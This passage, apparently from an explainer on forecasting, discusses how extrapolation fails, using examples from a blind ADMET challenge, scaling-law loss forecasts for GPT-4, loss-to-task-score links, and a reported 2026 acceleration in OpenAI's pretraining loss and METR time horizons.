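Even blind scores depend on how the laboratory makes its measurements. A solubility test, for example, may have a ceiling above which it can't distinguish one compound from another. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports that one team lowered its error on the final test set by correcting for such a ceiling. Such a correction is useful for predicting that laboratory's readings, but it may not improve predictions of the compounds' true solubility.

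Small differences in the final ranking mean little. Swain notes in *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* that the gaps between top entries in such challenges are often smaller than the noise in the data. With hundreds of entrants, the winning entry probably also had some luck, so it would tend to score a little lower on a second blind set.

### Predicting larger AI models

AI developers extrapolate when they use small models to predict the results of a much larger one. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model described a forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The company's researchers had fitted this curve to smaller models:

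loss = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the level that the loss approaches as C grows. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The researchers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its partial results, and the forecast was accurate.

The successful forecast for GPT-4 is good evidence that the curve held over the range of computation from the small models to GPT-4, for models trained in the same way. A close fit to the small models couldn't have established this, because other curves that fit them equally well would have given different forecasts. But this was only one forecast, and OpenAI published it together with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had made others that failed.

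Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined whether loss predicts scores on particular tasks, such as answering questions. A common formula is

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

Only 18 of 46 tasks re-examined from an earlier study (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement of this kind. On others, scores got worse as the models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. A curve fitted to scores from before a sudden rise cannot be used to predict when the rise will come.

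The results also depended on the data used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when they calculated the loss on web text, but C4 seemed better when they calculated it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and the trends differed between the studies for three of them. One task had a clear trend in the first study but none in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it. Their figure of 39% therefore describes one set of models and tasks, and they accept that better methods might make such forecasts more reliable. Even so, an accurate forecast of loss isn't enough to support a forecast of ability.

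### When a trend over time breaks

Extrapolating over time adds another risk, because the pace of progress depends on what researchers discover and how much companies spend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

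| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 |

The second rate is about seven times the first, so in the nine months after the break, loss would fall as much as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. Even a perfect fit to the points from 2022 through 2025 would have given a forecast that was badly wrong by late 2026. The small errors around the earlier line measured how steady progress had been and could not show how likely the rate was to change.

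The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. A fit with two lines has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), which must be estimated from only 13 models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

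It is also unclear whether the faster rate will continue. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then benefited from two years of research and larger training runs at about the same time. If so, part of the fall was a one-off, and extending the new line could be as misleading as extending the old one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. That makes a pure artefact less likely.

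Two broader indexes of ability, each combining many tests, show no break at the point where the loss does, according to Techkoll. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later models were far more capable. One reason is that loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

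A high R² is especially weak evidence that a trend over time will continue, because a long trend gives the actual values a wide range, which raises R². METR also estimates the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the doubling time for this length fell from about seven months to about three and a half for recent models. A steady seven-month doubling fitted to six years of data, with typical errors of half a doubling, would have an R² of about 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. If the doubling time then halved, the forecast for one year later would be too low by a factor of about 3.3.

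Researchers can test a trend on past data by fitting it to the points before a certain date, predicting the later points, and repeating this with other dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared possible trends by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three of its four measures of AI ability showed an acceleration, while a single straight line gave the best predictions for the fourth. This kind of test favours trends that would have predicted past data well, but it can't test them against a break in the trend that hasn't happened yet. A forecaster can still publish the curve, the date and the largest acceptable error in advance, then score the curve against a simple baseline such as last year's rate of progress.
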